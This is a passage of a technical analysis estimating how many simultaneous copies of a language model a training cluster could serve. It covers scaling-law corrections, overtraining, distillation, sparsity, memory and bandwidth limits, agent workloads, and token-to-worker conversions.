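| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The replication team didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. A lead Chinchilla researcher later confirmed that the original team had mistakenly averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and that the fitting software had stopped before it found the best constants.

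The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. This was a warning sign, because Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. The corrected constants also give about 20. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the growth exponents that follow from the original fit, 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for data.

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its penalty is 0.0815 for finite size (A/N^α) and 0.0752 for finite data (B/D^β). Halving N multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which adds 0.0222 to the loss. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty has to fall by that amount, to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as much text, or about 3.65 trillion tokens. Because the model is half as large, training compute rises only 1.3-fold.

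With 30% more training compute, the developer gets a model with the same predicted loss, and any given set of chips can run twice as many copies of it. The training-to-inference ratio rises 2.6-fold, from 4.2 trillion tokens to about 11 trillion. If training takes the same time as before, the new cluster must be 1.3 times as fast as the old one, so it can run 2.6 times as many copies.

The exchange rate soon gets worse.

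| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Copies on the same chips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | × 1.3 | × 2 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | × 5.2 | × 4 |
| Under 10.7 billion | No amount is enough | – | – | – |

A model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters can't match the original model, however much text it is trained on, because its size penalty alone is larger than the original's two penalties combined.

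These numbers are uncertain because they depend heavily on the formula's fitted constants. With the original constants, halving Chinchilla would take only 1.8 times as much text and 8% less training compute, which is implausible for a model that was already about the best size for its budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the runs and got a β of 0.459. With those constants, halving Chinchilla takes 6.6 times as much text and 3.3 times the training compute. But all 217 runs used less than 10²¹ FLOP, and Chinchilla used nearly 600 times that. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further a run is from those used to fit it. A reasonable central estimate is that halving a model takes 30% more training compute, but it could take a few times the original amount.

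### How far to go

The extra training reduces total compute only if the model runs enough afterwards. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated the model size that minimizes combined training and inference compute for a given quality. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text saves 17% of the total. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28%. With light use, the best model is only slightly smaller than the compute-optimal one, with 6 billion parameters instead of 7 billion for 100 billion tokens.

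If Meta had planned to fill Llama 3.1's training cluster with 540,000 copies for a year, they would have generated about 170 trillion tokens. By the same method with the corrected constants, the model of equal quality that needs the least total compute for that much use has about 235 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, and trains on about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. It would reduce total compute by about 22%, and the same chips could run about 930,000 copies. Even planning for very heavy use would therefore less than double the number of copies, although the formula is only a rough guide at a scale so far above the training runs it was fitted to.

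Smaller models have a larger advantage in cost than in FLOP, because chips are used less efficiently when generating text than in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilisation in training and 1% in generation. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model needed 1.3% more FLOP than the model with the lowest total compute, but it cost 36% more than the model with the lowest total cost.

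Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far developers can trade training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which reproduces their results, reports that overtraining can cut inference compute about fivefold at most, in return for about 16 times as much training compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar result, with about 20 times the training compute for a model a fifth of the size. The trade from pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model, spans about a factor of ten in both training and inference compute. Repeated sampling saves training compute but uses more inference compute, because a weaker model tries a problem many times. Where answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that using up to a million times the inference compute could substitute for up to 1,000 times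 the training compute.

Epoch AI concludes that a developer who can freely trade training compute against inference compute should spend similar amounts on each. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, the developer can do the same work with 10 units of each. A model balanced in this way generates about as many tokens in its lifetime as the ratio of its training compute to its inference compute per token. A high ratio would then partly reflect an expectation of heavy use. The argument fails if developers have already exhausted the known ways to reduce inference compute, which Epoch AI considers the most likely reason its conclusion could be wrong.

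Small models keep improving over long training runs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling throughout, but only the smallest model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that a formula fitted to ordinary runs, with up to 100 tokens per parameter, overestimates how much additional text helps in very long ones. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Larger models are trained on fewer tokens per parameter. For June 2024, Epoch AI lists 96 for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B.

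The case for small models is stronger when many copies can usefully attempt the same problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same inference budget, so a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Using formulas fitted to 106 models, they concluded that models should be much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The models they trained this way did better than Chinchilla-style ones. But every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scoring method relies on someone being able to pick out the right answer.

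Overtraining may also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this for several models, and its theoretical analysis suggests that the harm is greatest when the fine-tuning data differs most from the original training text. Roberts and colleagues also found overtrained models harder to fine-tune, but their small overtrained models still had an advantage afterward.

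### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, developers train a smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities provide more information than ordinary text, which contains only the token that came next. Where a text continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat", the teacher would also give some probability to "floor" and "sofa" and almost none to "Tuesday". Developers can also train the student on text the teacher writes, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.

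In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. The student and teacher models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Some experiments used six teachers trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and varied the students' size and training text. Others kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, so that learning directly from the text would not affect the results. The formula they fitted predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

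A teacher's size and training text affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Better teachers produce better students up to a point, then worse ones, an effect called the capacity gap. As teachers improved, their probabilities became harder for students to match. A developer with a very strong model may therefore get a better small student from a weaker teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beat ordinary training only if the student was trained with less than a certain amount of compute or text, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. Given enough text, a model of the same size did at least as well with ordinary training. When they counted all of the teacher's training compute toward a single student, ordinary training always produced a better model for the same total compute. A frontier developer usually meets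 the condition on the teacher, because it trains the large model to use or sell anyway.

Counting the teacher's training changes the training-to-inference ratio enormously. If the student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T parameters and trained on D_T tokens, the total compute is about:

6N_S·D_S + 2N_T·D_S + 6N_T·D_T

The first term is the student's training. The second is the teacher's forward passes over the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. Dividing by 2N_S gives the ratio for the student:

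3D_S + (N_T/N_S) × (D_S + 3D_T)

Suppose Meta had distilled Llama 3.1 405B into a student a tenth of its size, using 4 trillion tokens. Counting only the student's own training, the ratio is 12 trillion tokens. Adding the teacher's forward passes raises it to 52 trillion, and also adding the teacher's training raises it to 520 trillion. The ratio therefore varies 43-fold depending on which computation counts as the student's training. It increases because the compute used to train a large model is being divided by the compute needed to run a small one.

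The number of copies that could run at once depends more on the cluster than on how training compute is counted. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could run 540,000 copies of it at 10 tokens a second, or 5.4 million copies of the student. Distillation would take about 11% as much compute as the teacher's training, so if the chips worked as efficiently as before, the student would be ready about 11 days after the 100-day run ended. If the count is based on the student's own ratio, it must assume only the smaller cluster that could have trained the student in the time allowed. Dividing the 520 trillion tokens by the duration of the student's short run would give a meaningless answer.

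The student in this example would be worse than its teacher, but there is little direct evidence about which abilities it would lose. Busbridge and colleagues mainly measured loss on web text, and some of their students had lower loss than their teachers. But loss is an average, so it can hide a large decline in an ability that rarely comes up. The method for estimating model sizes that Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined relies on larger models recalling more obscure facts, so a student a tenth of its teacher's size would probably recall many fewer.

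### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model, the usual kind of sparse model, divides much of its network into many smaller networks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If a layer has 64 experts and the router selects 4, the other 60 do no computation for that token, though the router may send the next token to some of them.

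Kimi K2, a sparse model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed 31 times as much compute to train on the same 15.5 trillion tokens, and 31 times as much to generate each token. Because sparsity reduces both by the same factor, the compute used to train either model could generate 46.5 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on.

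Going by FLOP alone, each chip can run more copies of a sparse model. The cluster that could run 540,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B could run about 6.8 million copies of Kimi K2. But a cluster just large enough to train Kimi K2 in 100 days could run only about 540,000 copies of it, because it would have less than a tenth of the first cluster's computing power.

Kimi K2's quality would fall between that of a dense 32-billion-parameter model and a dense trillion-parameter model trained on the same text, so the gain from sparsity at equal quality is somewhere between 1-fold and 31-fold. Sparsity doesn't save memory, because different tokens use different experts and all trillion parameters have to be in memory. This limits how cheaply a developer can serve the model.

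Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, investigated how sparse a model should be. They defined sparsity as the share of experts that a token doesn't use and trained models of different sizes and sparsities at several fixed compute budgets. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best of them had more total parameters but fewer active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own runs at five budgets.

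A sparse model has fewer active parameters, so the same compute budget can train it on more tokens. The number of copies is still 3D ÷ (T × r), but a developer who makes the best use of sparsity will choose a larger D, which tends to raise that number. This extra, indirect gain disappears if the developer has no more text to add.

When Abnar and colleagues put no limit on total parameters, the best sparsity approached 100%. With a fixed total, as when memory is limited, the best sparsity was lower, because an overly sparse model does too little computation on each token, but it rose with the model's total size. The paper is inconsistent about how the best sparsity for a given size changes as training budgets grow, with a decrease in one passage and an increase in the summary. The analysis counts only FLOP, leaving out memory and the time chips spend exchanging data, both of which could be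 greater for sparser models.

Models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, whatever their sparsity, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks. Letting models reason in writing before they answered helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. If frontier models behave the same way, a sparse model can recover some quality by writing more, but the extra tokens reduce the gain in the number of copies that can run.

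### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying a factor of 2 from overtraining by 10 from distillation and 10 from sparsity gives 200 times as many copies on the same chips, which is almost certainly far too high at equal quality.

Overtraining and distillation are largely two ways to get the same small model. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can get a student to a given loss with less text than ordinary training, but can't beat ordinary training when both have enough text or compute. In the Chinchilla example, a model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters could never match the original, and Busbridge and colleagues' results give no reason to think that distillation would remove that limit.

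Developers can combine sparsity with either method, but the gains can overlap. Kimi K2 looks heavily overtrained because it trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, 24 times the Chinchilla ratio. But it trained on only 15.5 tokens per total parameter, slightly below the Chinchilla ratio. If an estimate already includes a gain from the rising number of tokens per active parameter in open-weight models, adding another for sparsity counts some of the same improvement twice.

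Epoch AI says that developers can often stack the techniques in Villalobos and Atkinson's table. This claim is most convincing for techniques that work differently, such as overtraining a model and then sampling it repeatedly, as Roberts and colleagues did, because one doesn't use up the benefit of the other. It is less convincing for two techniques that both remove parameters.

The starting model matters even more than the overlap. Llama 3.1 405B is dense and had only 39 training tokens per parameter, so a developer could still make large savings on a model like it. Kimi K2 is already sparse and has had a long training run. An estimate based on a current model's active parameters or measured serving speed already includes these gains. Applying a further efficiency factor requires evidence of an improvement that the model doesn't yet have, such as the later advances that help to lower prices.

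### Whether a smaller model's copies count

Before training begins, a developer decides how much to overtrain a model and how sparse to make it. The result is the developer's frontier model, so each of its sessions counts as a copy. Distillation uses that model as a teacher to train a student with different parameters, so running the student doesn't produce copies of the teacher. The claim that a training cluster can run millions of copies of the model it trained is therefore about the teacher, unless the author says otherwise.

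The distinction affects how much work a company can get done only if the smaller model does the work less well. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, show how much can depend on this. They estimated how many AI agents could run continuously on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, agents on the same chips would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, which is 11 to 57 times as many. Li and Bye compare only hours and note that the quality of the work varies.

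A model trained with less compute may also need many more tokens to get the same result. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many, to match a score that stronger models reached with 111,300. Under the square-root rule, a tenth of the training compute means a model about a third of the size, so the same chips could run about three times as many copies. On these questions, those copies together would get less than a quarter as much done as the copies of the stronger model.

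On easier tasks the smaller model may need no extra tokens, in which case nearly all of the additional copies are useful. A developer can also divide its chips between the two models. If Meta gave a tenth of the Llama cluster to the 405-billion-parameter teacher and the rest to the student, it could run 54,000 copies of the teacher and 4.9 million of the student. That is about nine times as many copies as the cluster could run with the teacher alone, but only about 1% of them would have the teacher's full abilities.

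## How serving hardware limits the number of copies

The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could run 540,000 copies of it only if they did as much arithmetic per second when generating text as in training. In practice, memory would limit them first, because each copy needs space on the chips for a record of its own session, and the chips have to read both that record and the model's parameters to write each token.

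### From the prompt to the reply

Serving a request takes two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens already exist, so the chips can work on thousands of them in parallel and use each parameter they fetch from memory in thousands of multiplications. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does.

During decode, the chips generate the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. They must fetch the active parameters again for every token. When serving only one session, they use each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per fetch. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as arithmetic units left idle while data arrives from memory.

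Engineers call the results that the chips store for earlier tokens the KV cache, short for keys and values, the two sets of numbers that attention uses. The review gives the size of the cache for one session:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. In 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes, that comes to about 516,000 bytes per token, or 4.2 GB for a session of 8,192 tokens.

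### Sharing the parameters among sessions

Developers recover much of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, or running each decode step for many sessions together. The chips fetch the parameters once per step and use them for every session in the batch. Each session has its own cache, however, so the caches can't be shared this way. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) gives the example of GPT-3, whose parameters take up 350 GB. One session of about 2,000 tokens adds only 2 GB of cache, but a batch of 256 such sessions adds 512 GB.

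With a sparse model, batching also increases the number of parameters the chips read at each step. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that providers spread the experts over many chips. With enough sessions in the batch, the tokens together use nearly every expert. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts this point at around 100 sessions for Kimi K2.6. Beyond that, the chips read all of the model's trillion parameters at each step, although each token uses only 32 billion.

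### A bound on tokens per second

Suppose the chips can read B bytes a second, the parameters take up W bytes, and each of b sessions has a cache of K bytes. Every decode step gives each session one token and requires the chips to read everything once, so:

tokens per second ≤ b × B ÷ (W + b × K)

Each session gets at most B ÷ (W + b × K) tokens a second. The parameters and caches also have to fit in memory, so W + b × K can't exceed the memory available.

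An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can read about 3.35 TB a second. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a developer would need two servers of eight H100s each. Together the servers have 1,280 GB of memory and can read 53.6 TB a second. Loading the parameters leaves 470 GB for caches, enough for 111 simultaneous sessions of 8,192 tokens.

| Sessions on 16 chips | Tokens a second, each session | Tokens a second, per chip | Share of peak FLOP/s |
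|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 66 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 2.6% |
| 32 | 57 | 113 | 9% |
| 111 | 42 | 291 | 24% |

Going from one session to 111 raises output about 70-fold and slows each session by only about a third. Adding more sessions would help further if there were room. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) derives the best batch size for short sessions, the point at which reading the parameters takes exactly as long as the arithmetic:

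best batch size = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

On an H100, arithmetic would limit decode only at a batch size of about 295 sessions. With 8,192-token sessions, the two servers run out of memory long before they reach that batch size.

The FLOP-based count puts 42 copies on each training chip, or 672 on every 16 chips. Their caches would have to share the same 470 GB, so each copy would have room for about 1,350 tokens (roughly a thousand words), including everything it has read and written.

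Real systems also fall short of the bandwidth limit. Epoch AI built a similar but more detailed model of inference and fitted it to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with another 5 milliseconds of delay per token. The 30% is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with each other. If the same figures applied to Llama on H100s, each of its 111 sessions would write about 12 tokens a second instead of 42.

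Memory is less of a constraint for a newer model on newer chips. Kimi K2.6's 4-bit parameters take up 500 GB, and its compressed cache uses about 35,000 bytes per token, a fifteenth of what Llama's uses. Epoch AI modelled it on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200s, with 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB a second of bandwidth. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, arithmetic limits the rack to about 870 sessions, though its memory has room for the caches of tens of thousands. Two thirds of that arithmetic is used to process the prompts.

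Epoch AI's calculation includes two techniques that providers use to get more output from the same hardware. In chunked prefill, the chips process part of a new prompt while waiting for data during decode. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the chips fetch the parameters less often. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples output in decode but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't help with prefill. With both techniques and the calibration, the rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second.

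### Fast copies or many copies

Small batches make each session faster but greatly reduce the number of sessions. In one set of test results in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed of each session from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Output fell about 30-fold while each session became about ten times as fast, so the number of sessions fell about 300-fold. The simple formula 3D ÷ (T × r) would give only a tenfold fall, because it assumes that total output stays the same.

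The bandwidth bound doesn't account for all of this loss. SemiAnalysis calculates a limit of about 3,000 tokens a second for a single session of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, on eight B200 chips with 4-bit parameters. Ordinary serving software falls far short of that because it runs as thousands of small programs, and the delays in starting and coordinating them add up. TileRT, software built to avoid these delays, reached 340 tokens a second with 8-bit parameters, for which the limit would be about 1,500. It used the whole server to serve one session at a time.

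A system can also run many sessions at once but serve each one poorly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system in which 1,536 simultaneous requests each got 31.9 tokens a second, and a tenth of them waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at a time, each got 160.9 tokens a second, and nearly all started within a fifth of a second.

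AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, makes such counts easier to compare by fixing the speed in advance. It runs simulated coding agents through recorded tasks of up to 200 turns, adding more agents until the system misses its targets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, with limits on the wait for the first token. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older chip with the same processor as the H100 but more memory. The comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage, because NVIDIA tuned that system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

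### How much of the arithmetic gets used

Meta's chips reached 38–43% of their peak FLOP/s when training Llama 3.1. For inference, Epoch AI has assumed 5–30%. The calculation for Llama gave 24% with full memory and perfect bandwidth, and about 7% with Epoch AI's fitted efficiency and delay. Utilisation is far lower with few sessions. *Chiplet Cloud* cites 1% for batches of about four, and the bandwidth bound gives the same figure for Llama on H100s.

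These percentages depend on whether the arithmetic for reading counts as useful work. In Epoch AI's example, writing 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 takes about 3.6% of the rack's peak 4-bit FLOP/s. The rack also reads eight tokens for every one it writes, and including those raises the share to 32%, without counting attention. Estimates that start from output tokens should use the lower figure, while those that already count prompt tokens in r, the speed of each copy, should use the higher one to avoid subtracting the compute for reading twice.

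Lower precision makes up for part of the loss. In decode, 8-bit numbers help mainly by halving the size of the parameters and caches. Llama 3.1 405B then needs 405 GB and fits on a single server of eight H100s, leaving 235 GB for caches. That is enough to hold the 111 sessions that previously needed 16 chips, and the server can run them at the same speed.

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the number of copies per chip, but output still falls short of the 421 tokens a second per chip implied by training. At 30% of peak bandwidth, the 16-bit model would write about 87 tokens a second per chip, and the 8-bit model about 174. Moving to 4-bit numbers could help further, but might reduce quality if the developer didn't train the model for it.

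### What DeepSeek's servers handled

DeepSeek published figures covering 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models in February 2025. Developers rarely disclose both how many chips they used and how much those chips produced. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them read from caches, and 168 billion output tokens, generated at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user.

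DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the disclosure, adds that the service used 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak. Each had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The average context was about 5,000 tokens. A prefill server processed 73,700 tokens a second, including cached tokens, and a decode server generated 14,800.

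At those rates, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, a total that matches the reported average. So about 42% of the chips were reading prompts, even though more than half the input came from the cache. The service's 1,814 chips wrote 1.94 million tokens a second, enough for about 93,000 sessions writing at once, or 51 per chip.

DeepSeek's service is a good test of the 3D rule because it used the same kind of chip that trained the model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, so the rule predicts about 4,630 output tokens a second per chip. The service averaged 1,070. The FLOP-based count was therefore 4.3 times too high, even for a sparse model with fairly short sessions, run by highly skilled engineers. Some of the gap may come from chips sitting idle when demand was low, although DeepSeek changed the number of servers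 over the day.

Other engineers have matched this performance. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server, using open-source software on 96 H100s. The test prompts were only about 2,000 tokens long, which speeds up generation because there is less cache to read.

### Agents that reread their own work

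A coding agent sends the model a new request after each step, and each request repeats nearly everything in the session so far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, launched the AgentX benchmark in August 2026 to measure this kind of work. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argue in *AgentX* that older tests, which use a single prompt of fixed length, no longer represent what AI services mostly do.

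AgentX uses 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from users who agreed to share them. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the software removes the text but keeps a record of each request's length, its timing and which parts of it repeat earlier requests. It then fills the requests with synthetic tokens and replays them for an hour, with different numbers of agents running at once. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

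If the chips processed all of that input every time, they would do about 320 forward passes per output token, and a FLOP-based count of 540,000 copies would drop to about 1,700. But Quilici and colleagues report that more than 95% of the input is in the cache. With 95% cached, the chips do 17 forward passes per output token, and the count is about 32,000. SemiAnalysis puts the highest possible share at 99.2% for the median case, which would mean fewer than four passes and about 150,000 copies. These counts are too high because they leave out the extra attention computation that long contexts require.

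Reusing a cache saves arithmetic, but the chips must store it and read it again for every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that a 128,000-token session with Llama 3 70B needs a 42 GB cache, on top of 140 GB for the parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B the cache would be 66 GB, so the 16 chips that held 111 short sessions could hold only seven of this length.

Agents also pause while their tools run, and their caches take up memory in the meantime. The developer can move the caches to cheaper storage and bring them back later. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested this with 512 active coding sessions on one server of eight B300 chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared storage for the caches raised output 3.7-fold over eight hours. Without the shared storage, the system spent 60% of its prefill work recomputing context it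 had already processed. WEKA has an interest in the result, but one would expect a lot of repeated work when caches don't fit in memory.

Epoch AI estimates that lengthening prompts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of the same chips 40-fold. This figure probably overstates the loss for agents, because the calculation assumes that the chips process the whole prompt from scratch for every request.

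SemiAnalysis reports an AgentX result for GLM 5.3 of 15,727 tokens a second per GB300, at 152 tokens a second for each user. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 100 agents per chip, but this is right only if the total excludes input. If the total includes cached input, which outnumbers output by hundreds to one, the true number could be less than one agent per chip. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states that a similar measure from Artificial Analysis, total throughput, does include cached input.

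### Why FLOP/s is a poor way to compare chips

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which models how a chip would handle a fixed set of agent workloads, in GB300-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Using FLOP/s to convert a fleet into H100-equivalents would therefore undercount the agents its GB300s can run by a factor of about ten.

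Connections between chips account for part of the difference. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of processor. A group needs to store the parameters only once for all its chips, so a larger group leaves more of each chip's memory for caches. The gain also shows up in growth over time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agent workloads with 2.6-fold growth in computing power.

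The Index is a model, so its ratios depend on the workloads it assumes, but benchmark results also show large gaps between chip generations. In NVIDIA's analysis of the AgentX results, the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up most of the memory of a small group of older chips.

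The next generation of chips may widen the gap again. In provisional results from NVIDIA (2026), 32 Vera Rubin chips served 1,024 simultaneous requests to Kimi K3, or 32 per chip, at about 50 tokens a second per request. At a slightly higher speed, 48 GB300s served 48 requests, or one per chip. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) finds that Amazon's and Google's chips come close to the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens, and sometimes beat it.

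### Correcting the count of 540,000

The table applies the main corrections in turn to the roughly 12,850 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Each copy still has to generate at least 10 tokens a second.

| Change | Factor | Copies at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| FLOP alone | – | 540,000 |
| Fit a cache of 8,192 tokens for each copy, in 16-bit numbers | ÷ 6.1 | 89,000 |
| Use 8-bit numbers for parameters and caches | × 2 | 178,000 |
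| Set aside 42% of the chips for reading, as DeepSeek did | × 0.58 | 103,000 |
| Lengthen each session to 128,000 tokens | ÷ 16 | 6,500 |

Even at Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth efficiency and with the extra delay, each copy would write about 12 tokens a second, so low efficiency doesn't reduce these numbers further. But it leaves the chips with little speed to spare. Speculative decoding would make generation faster, and the developer could then rotate sessions through memory, moving out the caches of sessions that aren't running. With the 1.6-fold to 2-fold gain that Epoch AI estimates, the cluster might support 200,000 to 250,000 copies with short sessions, averaging 10 tokens a second each.

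About 100,000 is a reasonable central estimate for short sessions without that rotation. Dividing 540,000 by the factor of 4.3 from DeepSeek's service gives about 125,000, which is similar. The figure for long sessions is less certain. Setting aside 42% for reading may be too much when nearly all the input is cached. The figure also counts only agents whose caches are on the chips at that moment, so agents waiting for their tools could add to it.

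The loss for long sessions would be smaller on newer hardware. Under the same assumptions, and before setting any chips aside for reading, a GB300 in a rack of 72 could run about seven 128,000-token sessions of Llama 3.1 405B at 10 tokens a second, compared with 0.9 for an H100.

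## How many tokens make one human worker

If sessions are short, the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could run about 100,000 copies, which together would write a million tokens a second. To convert that output into a number of human workers, we have to decide how many tokens equal a day of one person's work. Depending on the answer, the copies could match fewer than a thousand people or more than two million.

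Researchers convert tokens into workers using the speed of human language, the number of tokens an AI uses on a task that takes a person an hour, the computation done by the brain, or the price of the work. The comparisons below apply each conversion to a million tokens a second, or 86.4 billion a day, and define full-time work as eight hours a day. They assume a model that runs as fast as Llama 3.1 405B but is more capable, since Llama 3.1 405B couldn't do many of the tasks involved.

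### Speeds of human language

People type about 52 words a minute on average and read about 238. Eight hours of continuous typing comes to about 33,000 tokens, and eight hours of reading to about 152,000. Some forecasters assume that inner speech runs at 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day.

Epoch AI uses a faster rate, 380 words a minute, as the speed of human thought. At that rate, eight hours of work comes to about 240,000 tokens. Epoch argues that counting only the words people say or write would miss most of their work, because they think far more than that. Davidson has used a slightly higher rate, about 10 tokens a second, for everything a person thinks, says and writes. By that standard, a copy writing 10 tokens a second does as much as one person during that person's working hours.

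These rates are easy to measure or look up, but they don't measure how much a token accomplishes. Much of human thought is not in words, and a model may need a page of reasoning for something a person sees at a glance. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a human translator's thinking time. Reading speed is a particularly poor match for a count of written tokens, because chips process a prompt much faster than they generate a reply.

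### Tokens per hour of human work

Another way is to give a model and a person the same task, then compare the model's tokens with the person's time. Most of the data comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

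Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the estimate based on thinking speed. A million tokens a second would then match 11,000 to 108,000 workers.

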